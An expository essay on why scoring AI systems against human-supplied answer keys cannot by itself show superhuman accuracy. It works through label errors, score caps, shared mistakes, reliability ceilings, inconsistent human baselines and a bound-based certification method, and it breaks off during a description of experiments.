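# Why human-supplied ground truth cannot certify superhuman performance

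## What does it mean to grade a machine against human answers?

Researchers usually measure how good an artificial intelligence system is by giving it a test and counting how many of its answers match a list of answers treated as correct, called the ground truth. On many tests, people supplied that list. For example, radiologists read the scans, strong players chose the moves, or examiners gave the marks. This causes little trouble while the people are clearly better than the machine. It causes a good deal of trouble once the machine may be better, because the list contains some human mistakes, and a machine that avoids them is marked wrong.

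One chest X-ray shows the difficulty. It belongs to a woman in her sixties in the National Lung Screening Trial, a large American study of people at high risk of lung cancer. The trial's radiologists missed a nodule, a small spot in the lung that may be cancer. For *Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm*, Yoo, Kim and colleagues (2020) later ran a commercial program on the trial's images. The program scores each X-ray from 0 to 100 for the presence of a nodule, and they counted any score above 15 as positive. This X-ray scored 38, and doctors diagnosed the woman with lung cancer 86 days after it was taken.

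When a program flags a cancer that radiologists missed, a tester who grades it against their reading must record a false alarm, even though a later diagnosis or a biopsy, the usual way to confirm cancer, would show that the program was right. *Can Artificial Intelligence Replace Humans for Detecting Lung Tumors on Radiographs?* cites earlier studies in which radiologists missed about a fifth of the lung cancers visible on chest X-rays on the first reading. The same problem occurs outside medicine. In *Theia* (2026), models wrote captions for photographs of accidents and other incidents. The human labels omitted things that were in the pictures, including a bicycle accident, and models lost marks for describing them.

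### The terms

Ground truth means the answers that a test treats as correct, wherever they came from and whether or not they are true. ISO/IEC's international standard *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022) defines it as the value attached to a labelled item, and notes that this value need not correspond to the real-world one. A human answer key is ground truth made up of the judgments of one person or a panel.

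True accuracy is the share of items that a person or a system actually gets right, whether or not anyone can count them. The measured score is the share of items on which a system matches the key. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) calls true accuracy "oracle accuracy" and points out that many benchmarks have confounded it with the measured score. A lot of medical reporting has done the same. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* reviews 44 studies of software that looks for inflammation at the roots of teeth. In 33 of them, the key was an expert's reading of the same image the software received. In the review's words, a figure obtained that way "describes agreement with a reader".

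The measured score can be higher or lower than the true accuracy. The woman's X-ray lowers it, and a shared error, a mistake that both the system and the key make, raises it. In Yoo and colleagues' sample, 48 people received a lung cancer diagnosis within a year, and both the program and the radiologists missed four of them. If the key were made from the radiologists' readings, the program would be marked correct on all four. A perfect system would lose those four marks, and its score would equal the key's own true accuracy, which is the cap.

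Human agreement is how often two people judging independently give the same answer. It is easy to measure because it doesn't require knowing the truth, but it doesn't establish accuracy. Two people may agree because both are right or because the same blurred patch in an image misled both. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) treats each label as a noisy measurement of a true value and divides the noise by source: the difficulty of the item, the lasting habits or expertise of the person labeling it, and passing conditions such as tiredness. Habits and tiredness tend to make labelers differ, but a difficult item can mislead all of them in the same way, and then agreement stays high while accuracy drops.

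Last, the human baseline is the measured score of people who take the same test as the machine. People easily mistake it for the answer key, because humans supply both on many tests. *MindTopo* (2026), a benchmark of spatial puzzles, separates the two: the program that generated the puzzles also supplied the answers, and the five people who worked through the easier version supplied only the baseline. Where humans do supply both, the baseline depends heavily on how researchers calculate it. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) examines the baselines for SuperGLUE, a well-known set of language tests. On one task, the human score of 80% is an average over annotators who each worked alone. On another, the score of 93.6% comes from a majority vote among five annotators. A machine that scored 85% on both tasks would have beaten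 the human baseline only on the first, partly because the two baselines were calculated differently.

### Where the right answers come from

A test can take its answers from human judgment, later events or a mechanical check. With human judgment, someone looks at the item and decides. With later events, the tester waits to see whether the tumour grows, which side wins the game or whether the forecast comes true. With a mechanical check, a fixed procedure gives the same verdict whoever runs it. Examples include multiplying two proposed factors to see whether they produce the original number, running a program against a set of tests, and having a computer verify a proof line by line.

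People take part in all of these, so "human-supplied" is ambiguous. Somebody has to enter a death in a register, but that doesn't take judgement in the relevant sense. Cochrane, an organisation that publishes reviews of medical evidence and guidance on how to carry them out, separates outcomes that an observer reports without judgement, such as death from any cause or the result of an automated test, from outcomes that require it. Reading an X-ray requires judgement, and so does recording a heart attack, since someone has to apply a clinical definition to a patient's records. Cochrane is concerned about bias, because an observer who knows which treatment a patient received may judge the outcome differently. In grading machines, the distinction matters because of skill. A clerk who cannot play chess can still write down who won. If a more skilled person looking at the same thing would have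 written the same record, the recorder's limits don't affect the answer key.

By that standard, a biopsy sits somewhere in the middle. A pathologist has to judge the tissue, and *Simplified Artificial Intelligence Terminology for Pathologists* acknowledges that pathologists differ somewhat in their judgments. *The problem with the 'truth'* raises a similar doubt about using surgery and tissue samples as the reference for endometriosis. But a biopsy provides different evidence from an X-ray, so the pathologist's errors won't come from a rib hiding the nodule. Some answer keys lack even this much independence. *Comparison of radiological interpretation made by veterinary radiologists*, a commentary on a test of software that reads X-rays of dogs and cats, objects that the "correct" finding was the majority opinion of a group of readers that included the software.

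In practice, answer keys often mix human judgment with other evidence. *Deep learning workflow in radiology*, a primer, lists tissue results, follow-up examinations, a different kind of scan and clinical outcomes as possible references, but a person usually still has to read the other scan. Yoo and colleagues built a key for nodules by having two radiologists reread the X-rays alongside the patients' other screening X-rays and cancer details. This key still relied on human judgment, but the radiologists had the benefit of hindsight, and it was much better than the first reading.

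### Superhuman compared with whom?

*Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) calls "super-human performance" a vague term, which seems fair. In much of the literature on language models, it means only that a system has passed the average human score on a benchmark, and *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) puts the word in quotation marks when reporting this usage. Xu and colleagues define the average annotator precisely, as an imaginary one whose label is that of a real annotator picked at random. This imaginary annotator's accuracy equals the average accuracy of the real ones. The standard is clear but not necessarily high. For one SuperGLUE task, the human score came from online workers who earned an average of $3.60 an hour.

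Beating the best expert is a different achievement. It is what people had in mind when the computer Deep Blue played Garry Kasparov at chess. The "Levels of AGI" scale, which *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) sets out, reserves "superhuman" for systems that outperform 100% of humans and gives those at or above the 99th percentile of skilled adults the lesser title of "virtuoso". Even with such definitions the labels wander. That scale files AlphaGo, the Go program that defeated legendary players, under virtuoso, while *From AGI to ASI* (2026) names it as an example of a system that is superhuman in a single domain. (*From AGI to ASI* keeps "superintelligence" for systems with superhuman abilities across virtually all tasks. Breadth is a separate matter from how good a system is at one of them.)

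*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) defines superintelligence partly by whether a system surpasses ensembles of experts. A panel can be much harder to beat than its individual members, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. In *When is the 'ground truth' not quite the whole truth?*, Kucharski describes Francis Galton's classic 1907 report on hundreds of people who guessed the weight of an ox at a livestock show. The average guess was 1,197 pounds, and the ox weighed 1,198. A machine that was off by ten pounds would have lost to the crowd's average, though it might well have beaten the typical visitor.

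Grading a system against a human panel is especially awkward because panels often write the answer key. When they do, claiming that the system is better than the panel means claiming that it is better than the ground truth of its own test.

### An answer, a performer and a margin

To certify something is to produce evidence that ought to convince a person who doesn't already trust the system. The evidence needed depends on whether we are certifying an answer or the system that produces it. Someone who checks a proof learns that it is right, but learns very little about how often its author is right. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024), a paper on how a weaker verifier can check a stronger prover, cites work on both kinds of certification. Amit and colleagues study models that demonstrate the correctness of individual outputs to a fixed verifier, and Goldwasser and colleagues study how to prove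 that a whole model is probably approximately correct over a distribution of inputs.

*Refereed Learning* (2025) observes that established methods for verifying computations look ill-suited to assessing a model's accuracy, even for someone who has the model's code. Those methods can show that a program ran as written, but such a program can still give wrong answers about the world. The usual way to assess a performer is to compare its answers with the true ones on a large enough sample of items, so someone must find the true answer to each item. For AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, each true answer may require an expensive laboratory experiment.

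The lung cancer data show why a striking single answer proves so little about the performer. The program was right about the woman in her sixties and the radiologists were wrong. Over all 48 cancers, though, it caught 36 and they caught 41, and it also raised more false alarms among the people without cancer. Anyone who had seen only her X-ray would have ranked the two the wrong way round. (On the newer, digital X-rays the two were about level.)

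Showing that one performer is better also does not establish how much better it is. The Kardashev-style scale requires a "standardized margin" of, for instance, 2 between the system and the experts. This margin is the average difference divided by its statistical uncertainty, which shrinks as the number of tasks grows, so with enough tasks a trivial advantage would pass. Xu and colleagues' method instead gives, at a stated level of confidence, a minimum amount by which the system's true accuracy exceeds the average annotator's. The real gap may be much larger, and the method does not estimate it.

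### The claim, and the readings of it that people dispute

The claim that human-supplied ground truth cannot certify superhuman performance means that a system's score against a human answer key cannot, by itself, show that the system is more accurate than the key, or by how much. The score counts matches, so it would be the same if the system's answers were the key and the human answers were being graded. If the two agree on 90% of items, that figure does not show which was right on the other 10%. "Human-supplied" here means supplied by human judgment, so the claim does not cover a death that a clerk records or the result of a test suite that a programmer runs.

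The claim is hard to dispute in this form. A stronger version, that human labels can never show a machine to be better than people in any sense, is disputed and seems to go too far. Xu and colleagues argue that labels from several annotators can certify that a model beats the average annotator, and they conclude that some existing models for judging sentiment and for deciding whether one sentence follows from another had very probably done so. Besides the model's score, they need a measure of how much the annotators agree with one another and assumptions about how mistakes are distributed. One such assumption is that where the key is wrong, the model still chooses the right answer at least as often as any particular wrong one. The disagreement is therefore over how safe such assumptions are and whether beating the average annotator counts as "superhuman".

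The other dispute is about whether the task has a true answer that the key could get wrong. Kucharski describes 58,000 online comments that annotators tagged with emotions. Only two of five people tagged "Good because I've been waiting since September!" as approval, but approval became the official answer because the rule kept any tag that at least two people picked. A model trained on these official answers matched them better than 87% of the annotators did. Chew and colleagues allow for tasks like this one, where the true label may differ from person to person, and offer a statistical check on whether a task behaves as if it had one shared truth or many. The key is correct by definition if the question is which tags a group of readers will settle on under that rule, and the model really is better than most people at answering that question. But if the question is what the writer felt, the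 annotators were guessing, and the key is as fallible as a radiologist's reading.

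## Why can a perfect system not score full marks against a human answer key?

A perfect system gives the true answer to every item, so it loses a mark wherever the key is wrong. Toner and Storkey (2024), in *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels*, illustrate this with eight pictures from a collection of chihuahua photographs that a program gathered from the web. Four of the eight show muffins, which look like chihuahuas, but the key labels all eight as dogs. A classifier (a program that sorts items into categories) that never confuses the two therefore has a true accuracy of 100% and a measured score of 50%.

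An imperfect system's score is harder to work out, because the system loses marks for some right answers and gains marks for some wrong ones. The net effect depends mostly on whether its mistakes are on the same items as the key's mistakes.

### If the mistakes are independent

Suppose each item has k possible answers, only one of them correct. The key is right on a fraction h of the items, and the system is right on a fraction m. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so the system is equally likely to be wrong whether the key is right or wrong, and that the key's errors are spread evenly over the k − 1 wrong answers.

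The system and the key are both right on a share mh of the items, and the system gets those marks. They are both wrong on a share (1 − m)(1 − h), and there the system gets a mark only if it has picked the same wrong answer as the key, which happens one time in k − 1. The measured score s is the sum:

s = mh + (1 − m)(1 − h)/(k − 1)

For a perfect system m is 1, the second term disappears, and s = h. The cap is the key's own true accuracy.

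Suppose each question on a test has two possible answers and the key is right 90% of the time. A second person who is also right 90% of the time matches the key on 0.81 + 0.01, or 82%, of the items. A system with a true accuracy of 95% scores 86%, and a perfect system scores 90%. Higher true accuracy still earns a higher score, but each extra point of accuracy adds only 0.8 of a point. Toner and Storkey derive the same linear relation in terms of error rates. The score rises with true accuracy as long as the key does better than random guessing.

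Under these assumptions, testers can correct for the cap. A tester who knows that the key is 90% accurate can run the formula backwards and turn a score of 86% into a true accuracy of 95%. In *Evaluating Classifiers by Means of Test Data with Noisy Labels*, Lam and Stork (2003) found that surprisingly few imperfectly labelled items can replace one perfectly labelled item at realistic rates of mislabelling, if the rate is known and the errors are independent. In the example here, it takes about four to estimate the system's true accuracy equally well. Human labels could therefore in principle certify a machine much better than the people who wrote them. But the errors have to be independent, and the tester has to know how accurate the key is, which normally takes a better key.

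A perfect classifier can still have the highest expected score when the answer key has more mistakes in some categories than in others. *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2020) proves this for keys in which the chance of each mistake depends only on the item's true category and, within each category, the right label is more common than any single wrong one. The perfect classifier's expected score equals the share of the key's labels that are correct.

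In one of their examples, the classifier that matches its labels more closely is less accurate. The example has eight points, and each label has a one in four chance of being wrong. When trained on eight labels, the best-fitting classifier matches all of them but classifies only 75% of the points correctly. When trained on 32 labels, it matches only 75% of them but classifies every point correctly. The classifier can memorise the mistakes when there are few labels, but when there are many, the same point has conflicting labels and the best fit is to follow the majority.

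### The cap is higher than human agreement

In the two-answer example, the cap on a perfect system's score is 90%, although people agree with each other on 82% of the items. The cap is higher because either person may be wrong when two people disagree, whereas a perfect system loses marks only for the key's mistakes. Human agreement is therefore not the limit on a machine's score, though researchers often treat it as one, reasoning that a machine can hardly match people better than they match one another.

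Real labels show the same gap. *Spam Filter Evaluation with Imprecise Ground Truth* (Cormack and Kołcz, 2009) used 80,476 emails from Enron, each with two labels from web volunteers and a more careful label from the organisers of a spam-filtering competition. The two volunteer labels agreed on 89.9% of the emails, and each set of volunteer labels agreed with the careful ones on about 93.1%. A filter that reproduced the careful labels, without access to the volunteers' answers, would therefore agree with each set of volunteer labels about three points more often than the two sets agreed with each other.

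Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, found published papers, university lectures and a well-known textbook's slides that mistakenly treated agreement between annotators as the upper limit on a model's score, even though an earlier review had found 20 systems that exceeded it. They then simulated two annotators who follow the same rule but apply it with some randomness, and trained a simple model on their labels. On F1, a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms, the model scored 0.67 against the annotators, who scored 0.58 against each other. The model scored higher because it always gives the more likely answer, while each annotator sometimes gives the less likely one. When the simulated annotators had different thresholds, the model's advantage grew because it learned a compromise that was closer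 to each annotator than they were to each other.

The simulations also suggest why people believed in the lower limit for so long. A model that lacks information the annotators use can easily fall short of human agreement, and most older models did. Richie and colleagues describe a team whose belief in the lower limit led it to pay for a new set of judgments. The team considered existing tests of word meaning exhausted because systems had reached the level of human agreement on them.

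Even researchers who take errors in the answer key seriously can put the limit too low. In *Approaching Peak Ground Truth*, Kofler, Wahle and colleagues (2023) define a point past which a closer match with the reference no longer means better real-world performance. They rightly observe that a system that matched the reference perfectly would reproduce every mistake in it. They suggest that this cutoff probably lies between the agreement of different annotators and the consistency of one annotator who labels the same material twice, and that a model above the second figure has begun to fit noise. The inference about noise looks too strong. The two annotators in the first simulation by Richie and colleagues follow an identical rule, so they could be one person labelling everything twice. The model beat that person's consistency without seeing the test labels.

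It is better to estimate the key's accuracy directly. *TamilEOT* (2026), a dataset for detecting when a caller speaking Tamil has finished a turn, does this with a sample of 197 clips that a listener checked. Where the two sources of labels agreed, 99.3% of the labels were correct, and where they disagreed, 93.5% were. The weighted average is 97.1%, and a score much above that would mean agreeing with the labellers' errors. The best model scores 86.13%, so this cap does not yet limit it. But the estimate has the same weakness as the key, since it relies on one person's judgement of isolated eight-second clips, and three of the listener's 197 verdicts turned out to be wrong.

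### If the system and the key share mistakes

It is convenient to assume that a system's errors are independent of the key's, but this is often false. Suppose a test has 100 items with two possible answers each, and the key is wrong on 10 of them. System B is wrong on 8 items, including 6 where the key is also wrong. It loses marks on the 2 items where only it is wrong and the 4 where only the key is wrong, so it scores 94%, although its true accuracy is 92%. A perfect system would lose marks on all 10 items where the key is wrong and score 90%.

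| System | Mistakes | Of which shared with the key | True accuracy | Measured score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect system | 0 | 0 | 100% | 90% |
| System B | 8 | 6 | 92% | 94% |
| System B with its shared errors corrected | 2 | 0 | 98% | 88% |
| Exact copy of the key | 10 | 10 | 90% | 100% |

Correcting the six shared errors would make system B much more accurate but lower its score by six marks. On a two-answer test, a system outscores a perfect one whenever it shares more than half of its own mistakes with the key. With the same true accuracy but errors independent of the key's, system B would score about 84% by the formula. The other ten points come entirely from the overlap between its mistakes and the key's. An imperfect system can therefore score above the cap on a perfect system's score.

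Xu and colleagues assume that where the key is wrong, the model is at least as likely to be right as to repeat the mistake. System B also violates this assumption. On the 10 items where the key is wrong, it gets 4 right and repeats the key's mistake on 6, so its score overstates its true accuracy.

There are ordinary reasons to expect shared errors. Some items are hard for everybody. When *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (2026) simulates human and machine labels, it includes one source of difficulty that affects only people, one that affects only machines, and one that affects both. The Enron emails show how strong this effect can be among people. The first volunteer label differed from the careful one on 5,535 messages, and on 1,467 of those the second volunteer label was wrong in the same way. If the mistakes had been independent, the number would have been about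 380. (Some of the 1,467 may be errors in the careful labels. Cormack and Kołcz put the error rate of those at about 0.5%, or some 400 messages, so they cannot account for most of the overlap.)

Training is another reason, particularly for machines. Developers often train a system on labels from the same people who label the test, working under the same instructions. Random slips mostly average out in training, as in the example with 32 labels, but the system learns the annotators' habitual errors. Toner and Storkey describe annotators who label wolves as dogs more often than as wolves. On a test labelled this way, the system with the best expected score calls wolves dogs, and a system that has learned to recognise wolves loses marks. More labels from the same annotators would only reinforce the mistake.

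Errors that systems share with the answer key can reverse a ranking even when both systems are very good. The best spam filters that Cormack and Kołcz discuss misclassify under 0.5% of messages, while people who label messages by hand misclassify 3% to 7%. Against labels with a 6% error rate, a filter with a true error rate of 0.5% could appear to have a rate between 5.5% and 6.5%, depending on how many of its mistakes it shares with the labels. A filter with a true error rate of 1% could appear to have a rate between 5% and 7%. If the worse filter shares all its mistakes with the labels and the better one shares none, the worse filter appears better, with a measured error rate of 5% against 6.5%.

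Imperfect keys still seem to separate strong systems from weak ones quite well. When Cormack and Kołcz ranked 17 filters, the careful labels and the volunteers' labels gave the same order except for two swaps between neighbours. Toner and Storkey found that, under several kinds of label error, imperfect labels were good enough for choosing when to stop training a model, including some kinds for which their theory gives no guarantee. Imperfect keys are least trustworthy when the systems are close together and make fewer mistakes than the key, which is when somebody would want to claim superhuman performance.

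A leaderboard, which publicly ranks systems by measured score, can reward systems for imitating annotators. A developer who tries many changes and keeps those that raise the score will keep some that make the system more accurate and some that bring it closer to the annotators' habits, because the score doesn't distinguish between them. Near the score a perfect system would get, greater accuracy can add few marks, so a larger part of any further improvement has to come from matching the key's mistakes.

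Someone has to recheck the items to tell the system's errors from the answer key's. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) compares models' accuracy before and after correcting some of the labels. In *Posthoc Verification and the Fallibility of the Ground Truth* (2021), people judged the answers afterwards and often approved the key's answers at a lower rate than the tested systems' answers.

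### Ratings on a scale

Many tests ask for a number instead of a category, such as a mark for an essay. Testers then usually report the correlation between the system's ratings and a person's, which is 1 when the two have a perfect increasing linear relation and 0 when they have no linear relation. Here too a perfect system scores below 1. How far below depends on the reliability of the person's ratings, which is the share of their variation that reflects real differences between the things rated. Chew and colleagues take this definition from classical test theory. In their example of a noisy response, a person who watches three hours of television a day might report two hours on one occasion and four on another.

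Write an examiner's mark as X = T + E, where T is the essay's true quality and E is an error unrelated to it. A perfect predictor gives T. The covariance of T and X, which measures how far they vary together, is just the variance of T, because the error has no tendency to rise or fall with quality. To get the correlation, divide by the standard deviations of T and of X:

correlation of T and X = SD(T)/SD(X) = √reliability

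If an examiner's marks have a reliability of 0.64, a perfect predictor correlates with them at 0.80. Two equally reliable examiners with unrelated errors correlate with each other at only 0.64, because both sets of marks contain noise. The psychologist Charles Spearman described this weakening of correlations in 1904, and statisticians call it attenuation. Neuroscientists who test models against noisy brain recordings usually call the resulting limit the noise ceiling.

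Averaging several examiners' marks raises the limit because their separate errors partly cancel. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of n examiners, each with reliability r, as nr/(1 + (n − 1)r). For four examiners with reliability 0.64, the average has a reliability of about 0.88, and the limit for a perfect predictor rises to about 0.94.

Shared errors cause the same trouble here as they did for system B. Suppose all the examiners favour long essays, although length has nothing to do with quality. Half of the variation in marks comes from quality, 14% from length and 36% from each examiner's own noise. The examiners still correlate with one another at 0.64, so a tester who estimates reliability from their agreement gets 0.64, when the true figure is 0.50. A perfect judge of quality now correlates with one examiner at about 0.71, while a system that rewards length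 exactly as the examiners do reaches 0.80. Adding examiners doesn't help, because as their number grows, the perfect judge's correlation with their average mark levels off at about 0.88, while the imitator's approaches 1.

### Instruments make mistakes too

The same arithmetic applies when the key doesn't come from people. Su (2024), in *On Truthing Issues in Supervised Classification*, uses "labeler" for anything that assigns labels, including a sensor, a laboratory test or another classifier, and notes that all of them make errors. Sensors pick up noise or have their view blocked, and laboratory results are not always definitive. If a laboratory test is right 98% of the time, a perfect system scored against it can get no more than 98%.

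Instruments and people can also contribute to the same error. Kofler and colleagues explain that in fluorescence microscopy, a neuron looks larger or smaller depending on the brightness threshold the researcher sets. Even a careful expert's outline of the neuron therefore depends partly on that setting.

An instrument or test, such as a biopsy, can make different mistakes from the ones people make. Suppose that a machine is right 95% of the time and doctors 90%, and that a laboratory test with 98% accuracy supplies the key for a yes-or-no question. If the test's errors are independent of everyone else's, the machine scores about 93% and the doctors about 88%. Both scores are too low, but the machine still ranks first, and the gap is close to the true five points. If other doctors write the key instead, the doctors being tested may share their training and habits, and so gain marks for making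 the same errors. The machine gains those marks only if it has learned the same habits. An instrument loses its advantage when the system receives the same faulty reading that produced the key, such as an image taken through a scratched lens.

### Questions with no single right answer

The argument so far assumes that each item has a true answer. Suppose instead that annotators must decide whether a joke is offensive, and 60% of people would say it is. If one randomly chosen person supplies the key, no system can expect to match it on more than 60% of such jokes. This cap looks like the earlier ones, but it doesn't measure the key's accuracy, because nobody has made a mistake.

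Adding annotators also has a different meaning here, because it changes the question from what one person thinks to what most people think. The majority of a panel of five would choose "offensive" about 68% of the time. The majority of a very large panel would almost always choose it, so the cap would be close to 100%, but the larger panel would not have corrected the 40%. As with the emotion tags described earlier, a system that always matched the panel would have shown only that it can predict the majority.

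Low agreement among annotators does not alone show whether a test's questions have correct answers. Two radiologists may disagree about whether an X-ray shows a medical device, even though the device is either present or not. Two readers may also disagree about whether a joke is funny, and they may never settle it.

Chew and colleagues tried to separate the cases using 500 sentence pairs. Four annotators judged whether one sentence followed from the other and explained each answer. Two months later, they reviewed all the answers and explanations without knowing whose they were. If an error means an answer that differs from the consensus, the odds of an error were about nine times as high on ambiguous items as on the others. If it means an answer that its own author later rejected, the odds were about a third lower on ambiguous items. Many of the answers that count as errors by the first standard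 were therefore readings that the annotators stood by. The ninefold figure is partly a result of the researchers using the annotators' own answers to identify ambiguous items. People can also stand by a mistake, so the second standard isn't conclusive either.

When the people who write an answer key often disagree, the test also loses its ability to distinguish good performers from bad ones. In *The Illusion of Human AI Parity Under Uncertainty*, Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026) note that if two doctors disagree about a diagnosis, a coin toss between their answers will match one of them. A third doctor could break the tie, but a different third doctor might have broken it the other way. In their analysis of chest X-rays, radiologists who had not helped write the key matched it about 95% of the time when all five people who wrote it had agreed, and about 63% of the time when only three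 had.

They recommend reporting scores separately for each level of agreement and relying mainly on the items where agreement is high. This is a sensible way to expose a weak system that looks as good as an expert only because the key is so uncertain. It helps less with a system that may be better than the experts, since its advantage should show most on the items that experts find hard, where the comparison becomes unreliable.

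For questions of opinion, some researchers no longer assume that there is one correct key. *Every Ground Truth is a Human Construction, not an Objective Truth* (2026) recommends making several keys for the same problem and comparing a system's results on each. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) keeps a single upper limit on scores but calculates it from the spread of people's answers. It divides each item's annotators into two groups, one to estimate how predictable the labels are and the other to score the system. If a system beats the limit by more than chance allows, the rule is to suspect that the estimate was too low, that test labels had leaked into training or that the two calculations didn't match. The rule explicitly excludes concluding that the system is superhuman. That is reasonable when the task is to predict people's answers,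 but it means no score on such a test could count as evidence that a machine reads emotions better than people do.

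## If a machine beats the human score on such a test, what has been shown?

A machine that beats the human score has matched the answer key more often than some group of people did, under one way of calculating their score. The method of calculation makes a large difference. Suppose all the annotators in a pool have a true accuracy of 90% on yes-or-no questions and make their mistakes independently. A tester could report any of these figures as the human score:

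| What the tester compares | Human score |
|---|---|
| One person with one other person | 82% |
| One person with the majority of three others | 88% |
| One person with the majority of a panel of three that includes that person | 91% |
| The majority of five people with the majority of three others | 96% |

The people are equally accurate in every row. The third figure is higher than the second because each person's own vote helps decide the key. The fourth is higher still because a vote among five people removes most individual errors. A machine with a true accuracy of 95% would score about 92% against a key set by the majority vote of three people, so it would outscore any one person but not the panel of five.

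### Who takes the test and who writes the key

Real tests differ in the same way. SQuAD is a popular set of questions about Wikipedia passages. For its first version, the researchers took one worker's answer as the human answer and graded it against the other workers' answers. Declerck and colleagues think this probably underestimated human performance. For the second version, the researchers took a majority vote of the workers' answers as the human answer.

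Including a person's own vote in the answer key can raise that person's score substantially. In *Assessing the performance of artificial intelligence in detecting electrographic status epilepticus*, Alsherbini, Armenta Salas and colleagues (2026) had five to seven specialists read each of 604 brain-wave recordings for signs of a dangerous, prolonged seizure. One specialist found 75% of the cases when the key was the majority vote of all the readers, but only 60% when the researchers left out that specialist's vote. Another specialist's figure fell from 40% to 25%.

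Leaving out the reader's vote is the fairer comparison, since the machine has no vote either. By this method, the program found a median of 100% of the cases and the specialists found 60%, although the program also raised more false alarms. But removing a vote changes the key as well as the score. The full group's majority identified only eight cases, and the reduced groups identified between three and eight, so a single recording could move a reader's result by as much as 33 points. (Some of the authors work for Ceribell, the company that makes the program.)

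Declerck and colleagues also found that on almost all the tasks in SuperGLUE, the set of language tests, people answered only a sample of the questions that the machines answered. The sample was 100 questions for six tasks, including BoolQ, where it made up 3% of the test. People scored 89.0% on BoolQ and the best of the leading systems scored 92.4%. With 100 questions, chance alone could move the human score by about six points either way, so the system's lead is weak evidence that it does better than people on this test.

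On another task, a majority vote of four people disagreed with the key on 18.2% of the answers, but some of those disagreements may be the key's mistakes. For a question about what affects a moving object's change of motion, the key marks "Mass of the object" correct and "The object's mass" wrong. A person has no sensible way to match the key on both, but a machine might, because it can pick up accidental patterns that the training questions share with the test questions.

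Declerck and colleagues conclude that, up to 2023, there was no real evidence for claims of superhuman language understanding. They add that nobody had shown the claims to be false either. They recommend, among other things, publishing each annotator's answers so that other researchers can recalculate the human score.

### Beating everyone by predicting the consensus

Even with a fair baseline, a machine can outscore every individual just by giving the answer most people would give. This may be a real improvement. If people's mistakes are random slips, the majority of a large group is nearly always right, and so is a machine that predicts the majority's answer. Xu and colleagues cite a 1970 finding by the psychologist Goldberg that a simple model trained to mimic experts' predictions could outperform the experts. Automatic measures of translation quality can also outrank human raters.

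However, a machine that predicts the consensus makes the consensus's mistakes. Imagine a test of 100 yes-or-no questions. Everyone answers 70 of them correctly, but on each of the other 30, 60% of people give the wrong answer. The average person is right on 82 questions, while the majority of a large panel is right on only 70. If the majority's answers become the answer key, the average person scores 88% and a machine that predicts the majority scores 100%. The machine beats the average person on the test even though it answers 12 fewer questions correctly.

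### Certifying a machine from human agreement

Xu and colleagues offer the strongest reason to think that human labels can nevertheless certify a machine as better than people. Without knowing the true answers, they use the labels to calculate an upper limit on the average annotator's true accuracy and a lower limit on the machine's. If the machine's lower limit is above the annotators' upper limit, the machine is more accurate than the average annotator.

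The limit on the annotators comes from how often they agree. Suppose first that they all have the same true accuracy, p, and that two of them agree on a share A of the items. They agree if both are right or if both make the same mistake, so A is at least the chance that both are right. The first assumption is that one annotator is at least as likely to be right when another is right as in general. The chance that both are right is then at least p × p, which gives:

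A ≥ P(both right) ≥ p², so p ≤ √A

This assumption is usually safe, because items that are easy for one person tend to be easy for others. It always holds if the tester draws annotators at random from a large pool for each item. When a share q of the pool would get an item right, two random members are both right with probability q². The average of q² over all items is never less than the square of the average q.

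The proof needs a change if the annotators differ in accuracy. Suppose one annotator is always right and another is right 60% of the time. They agree on 60% of the items, and the square root of 0.60 is about 0.77, which is below their average accuracy of 0.80. Xu and colleagues therefore average the agreement over all pairs, including each annotator paired with themselves, where agreement is 100%. Every pair's agreement is at least the product of the two accuracies, and the average of those products over all pairs is the square of the average accuracy. The square root of the average agreement is therefore a proven upper limit on the average accuracy. Xu and colleagues also use the figure without the self-pairs as an approximation, and the two figures converge as the number of annotators grows.

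The limit on the machine comes from its score against the annotators' pooled labels, such as their majority vote. Its score and its true accuracy have one part in common:

score = P(key right and machine right) + P(key wrong and machine repeats the mistake)

true accuracy = P(key right and machine right) + P(key wrong and machine right)

The machine's true accuracy is therefore at least its score if, on the items where the key is wrong, the machine is right at least as often as it repeats the key's mistake. Xu and colleagues call this second assumption mild, since even random guessing satisfies it. For questions with more than two answers, they state it slightly too weakly for the proof, requiring only that the machine choose the right answer at least as often as any single wrong one. A machine could meet that condition and still copy most of the key's mistakes, if those mistakes are spread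 over several wrong answers.

### A worked example

Take three independent annotators with a true accuracy of 90% on yes-or-no questions. Any two agree on 82% of the items, so the approximate limit on their accuracy is √0.82, or about 0.906. Including the self-pairs raises the average agreement to 88% and gives a proven limit of about 0.938. Their majority vote is right on 97.2% of the items. Three machines whose mistakes are independent of the annotators' would do as follows:

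| Machine's true accuracy | Score against the majority | Above 0.906? | Above 0.938? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 97.2% | Yes | Yes |
| 95% | 92.5% | Yes | No |
| 92% | 89.6% | No | No |

All three machines are better than the annotators, but the method fails to show this for the one at 92%, and with the proven limit it also fails for the one at 95%. Failing the test is therefore not evidence that a machine is worse than people. A machine needs a true accuracy of about 93% to pass the approximate limit, which is valid here because these annotators are equally accurate, and about 96% to pass the proven one. More annotators would make the proven limit easier to pass, because with ten it falls to about 0.915.

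### Experiments with known answers

To check the method, Xu and colleagues made pictures containing 20 to 40 coloured shapes and asked ten online workers to name the most common colour or shape. Each task had 100 pictures, and the program that drew them recorded the right answers. The workers were right about 84% of the time on colour, which had three options, and 54% on shape, which had five. The researchers tested a stronger and a weaker machine on each task.

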